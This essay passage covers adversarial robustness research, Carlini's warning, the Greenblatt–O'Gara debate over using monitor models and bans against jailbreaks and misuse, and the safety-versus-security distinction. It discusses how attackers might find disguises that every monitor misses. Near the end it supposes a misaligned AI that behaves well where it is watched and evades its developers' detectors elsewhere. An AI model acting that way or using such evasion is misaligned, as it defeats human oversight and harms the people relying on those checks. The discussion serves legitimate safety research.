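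### Better testing and more researchers

The fourth argument, that the image work taught people how to test defences, has the best evidence. The team that broke the twelve language-model defences used adaptive attacks, which had already worked on images. Ford and colleagues also suggested measuring accuracy in random noise, a simple test that needs no attacker. None of the failed image defences they examined had improved this accuracy, so the test would have exposed the problem.

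But most of this was known by 2020, and researchers don't need to keep working on small perturbations to remember it. The methods also carry over only partly. FAR.AI's Adam Gleave asked Carlini whether text would be easier to defend than images. Carlini said it might be, because there are far fewer possible inputs to search. His greater concern was that he didn't think anyone could reliably tell whether a language-model defence worked.

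The last argument is that adversarial examples draw machine learning researchers' attention to alignment. Even the critic who proposed the function contest thought they had been very good at this, though that is only an impression. A problem that attracts researchers with clear scores can just as easily keep them working on those scores instead of on alignment.

### Does robustness to one kind of change carry over to others?

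If robustness to small perturbations is going to make advanced AI safer, it should help with other problems too. A standard test damages CIFAR-10 pictures in fifteen ways, such as noise, blur and fog, each at five levels of severity. Yin and colleagues compared an ordinary network, an adversarially trained one, and one trained with AutoAugment, which uses a varied mixture of altered pictures, such as rotated ones. AutoAugment's designers had chosen the mixture to improve ordinary accuracy, not robustness.

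| Change to the picture | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3% | 87.3% | 96.9% |
| Shot noise (grain, as in low light) | 67.7% | 82.8% | 78.3% |
| Glass blur | 56.8% | 80.2% | 76.2% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 72.6% | 94.6% |
| Average over all fifteen | 77.3% | 81.0% | 86.1% |

Adversarial training helped a great deal with noise and blur but did harm in fog. The losses were worst at the highest severity, where Ford and colleagues found that accuracy fell from 76.6% to 44.2% in fog and from 85.7% to 55.3% when they reduced the contrast. (At least one later commentary gives the contrast figures as the result for fog.)

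Whether adversarial training helped overall depends on how one averages the results. It raised average accuracy by almost four points. But Yin and colleagues also divided each network's error rate under each kind of damage by the ordinary network's error rate under the same damage, and by the average of these ratios, adversarial training was 8% worse than ordinary training. It nearly tripled the error rate in fog, from 10% to 27%, but cut it by about half under glass blur. AutoAugment was better than adversarial training on both measures, though this test did not measure how it would do against an attacker.

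Yin and colleagues explained most of the pattern by *spatial frequency*. Noise changes brightness from one pixel to the next, which is high frequency, while fog and low contrast change it gradually across the picture, which is low frequency. Adversarial training made the network ignore fine detail and depend on broad patterns, which fog damages. To test this, they trained a network on random noise with the same frequencies as fog. This training should have helped, but accuracy in the most severe fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%, so frequency can't be the whole explanation.

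Recent results are mixed. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) considers training data with a misleading clue that matches the right answer in 95% of the training examples but is useless in the test. Training against small changes usually makes a network worse at coping with such a shift. The paper's theoretical analysis also finds that it can help, depending on how strong the misleading clue is and how easily the features separate the classes.

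*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) tests systems that combine an image network with a language model to answer questions about pictures. When the image network was adversarially trained, attacks built on an ordinary one almost never worked. This benefit could matter for AI agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. But attacks built on one robust network worked considerably better on other robust networks, so an attacker who knows that a company uses adversarial training can build attacks on their own adversarially trained network.

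Adversarial training has had similarly limited effects on language models, as Nasr and colleagues showed by breaking trained defences. None of these studies found that making a model robust to small changes made it robust in general.

### Carlini's warning

Carlini told the alignment researchers that he worked in computer security and knew little about their subject, and he offered his own field as a warning. He estimated that researchers had written more than 9,000 papers on one small problem in ten years and made very limited progress. His example was a picture of a cat that a network labels guacamole. He said that nobody has a reason to cause this particular error, but that any five-year-old can tell a cat from guacamole.

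He also showed a graph of the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. In 2020 the scores were rising so steadily that he was fairly optimistic. A straight line through them would have reached about 90% by the time of his talk, but progress had levelled off. The best reported score has since passed 74%, which is still far below 90%.

Carlini thought alignment researchers had perhaps less time and a harder problem, since nobody can write a formula for whether a model has explained how to build a bomb. Even with such a formula, an attacker or tester would need its value to change gradually, so that they could tell when a search was getting closer. He expected claims of robustness that nobody could properly define or check. He advised choosing problems that don't require solving adversarial examples, because anyone who has to solve those as well is going to lose.

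Research on small perturbations probably diverted less effort and money from other AI safety work than the number of papers suggests. Most of the papers came from machine learning academics who might otherwise have worked on something unrelated to safety, and the known safety grants came to only about $6 million. The diversion is clearer for the people those grants supported and for safety researchers who chose the topic themselves, but nobody has estimated what they would have achieved elsewhere.

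### Preventing misuse without robust models

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Aidan O'Gara argued that safety researchers should do more work on adversarial robustness because it could prevent catastrophic misuse. He said that AI systems might soon be able to help someone make a biological weapon, and that users could get around the training companies used to make models refuse such requests. He accepted that a decade of defences had mostly failed, but thought researchers could make progress if they studied language models and more realistic attackers. He suggested that robustness should make up no more than 5% to 10% of safety research.

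His case assumed that companies would keep the most dangerous models private but let the public use them. If criminals can download a model, they can train away its refusals. He also criticised existing research for defining attackers too narrowly, so his argument gives little support to work on small changes to images.

Ryan Greenblatt replied that companies might not need models much more robust than those of the time. He set out a plan in Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*. A company would remove dangerous biology from its main model's training data and offer a separate biology model only to customers who prove their identity, for instance with a passport. Several monitoring models would look for suspicious queries, and experts would read the most suspicious ones. The company would ban anyone who tried to misuse or even just jailbreak the model, and report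 would-be terrorists to the police.

The plan gives the defender a repeated game. Greenblatt assumed that a weapon-maker without expert knowledge would need at least a hundred answers. If the monitors catch each dangerous query with a probability of only 5%, the chance of catching him before he finishes is

$$1-0.95^{100}\approx 99.4\%$$

The company could afford this if the monitors flagged only one harmless query in a thousand. Greenblatt recognised that many people might try. With 200 independent attempts, the chance that at least one would succeed is about 70%. He therefore proposed that the company should strengthen the system considerably or shut it down if more than three police investigations were open at once.

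O'Gara answered that the monitors are AI models too, and would save money only to the extent that attackers couldn't fool them. He calculated that without monitors, having people read a subscriber's 300 queries a month, at 15 seconds each, would cost $6.25 a month at a wage of $5 an hour and $18.75 at $15 an hour. The subscription he had in mind cost $20. He agreed that the models of the time could probably catch 5% of dangerous queries, but expected the task to get harder as models began to accept images. Greenblatt suggested that some of the monitors could ignore the images and read only the model's reply.

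The 99.4% figure also depends on the queries being independent. A user who finds a disguise that every monitor misses can use it for all hundred queries. Greenblatt argues that nobody can search for such a disguise without risking a ban, though an attacker could practise on a copy of the system built from public models. He wanted red teams to try this. *Shared Vulnerabilities* found that image defences which worked in different ways were still sensitive to attacks in similar places, which gives some reason to suspect that different monitors may also share weaknesses.

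Greenblatt's plan follows Carlini's advice fairly closely. It makes the problem easier by limiting how often the attacker can try, and it doesn't require any one model to withstand every attack. Both sides agreed that better robustness would help and that nobody had yet publicly built and tested such a system. They disagreed about how much robustness a company needs.

### Safety and security

People in these disputes often mean different things by "safe". Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, traced the difference to two older traditions. Safety work tries to stop a system from harming the world around it, usually assuming that nobody intends the harm, while security work protects a system from people who want to damage or exploit it.

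| | Safety | Security |
|---|---|---|
| Usual cause of failure | Accident, poor design or unfamiliar conditions | A person who adapts to the defences |
| Usual method | Estimate how often failures occur and reduce the average harm | Find the worst case and defend against it |
| Effect of one known failure | Adds one case to the statistics | May defeat the whole defence |

The methods differ because accidents happen at a fairly stable rate, so an engineer who has recorded enough of them can estimate how often they will happen in future. Past rates are much less useful for predicting attacks, because an attacker can repeat any failure he finds.

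Qi and colleagues think each field neglects something when it absorbs the other. A group that thinks only about attackers may reject a measure that takes little effort and prevents many accidents, because a determined person can get around it. Their example is an image defence that attackers had broken but that still made a network considerably better at handling ordinary noise and blur. A group that thinks only about accidents may never ask what a hostile user could do. In one technical report on a Meta language model, Qi and colleagues counted 299 uses of "safety" and five of "security", and none of the five was about attacks on AI.

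They use jailbreaks to show how safety and security researchers can judge the same event differently. Critics say that a chatbot's instructions for a bomb are usually too naive to be dangerous, which is a safety judgement. From a security standpoint, the safeguard has failed whether or not the answer was useful, and researchers should learn to build better safeguards before models can provide anything more dangerous.

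Confusing safety with security has practical effects. A US National Science Foundation programme on safe learning systems excluded research on attackers, so its money could not fund work on robustness to attack, even for researchers who consider that work safety. Safety rules for medical devices didn't ensure that manufacturers considered hackers, so US regulators had to issue separate guidance in 2014. Chinese and Russian each use one word for both safety and security, which complicated negotiations over nuclear weapons and could do the same for AI.

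Research on small perturbations borrowed the worst-case method from security but usually didn't consider a realistic attacker, as Gilmer and colleagues complained. It also left out most of the accidents that safety engineers worry about, such as those caused by fog. This helps explain why people in both security and safety have found its results hard to use.

A misaligned AI system doesn't fit well into either the safety or the security tradition. Nobody intends the harm, which makes it a safety problem, but the system might adapt to its developers' defences as an attacker would. The forum post *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* compares it to prisoners who do maintenance work in a prison. If the guards watch one office, the prisoners may work well there and dig their tunnel in the next one. Making part of a system's reasoning visible could likewise make it more useful without making it secure.

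Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, replied that developers should try to prevent such an opponent from arising. If they succeed, nobody will be searching for weaknesses in their detectors. In his view, the detectors would then need extreme reliability rather than resistance to attack, because one accidental failure could create an opponent who is hard to remove. By that standard, a robust accuracy of 75% against small changes is far too low.
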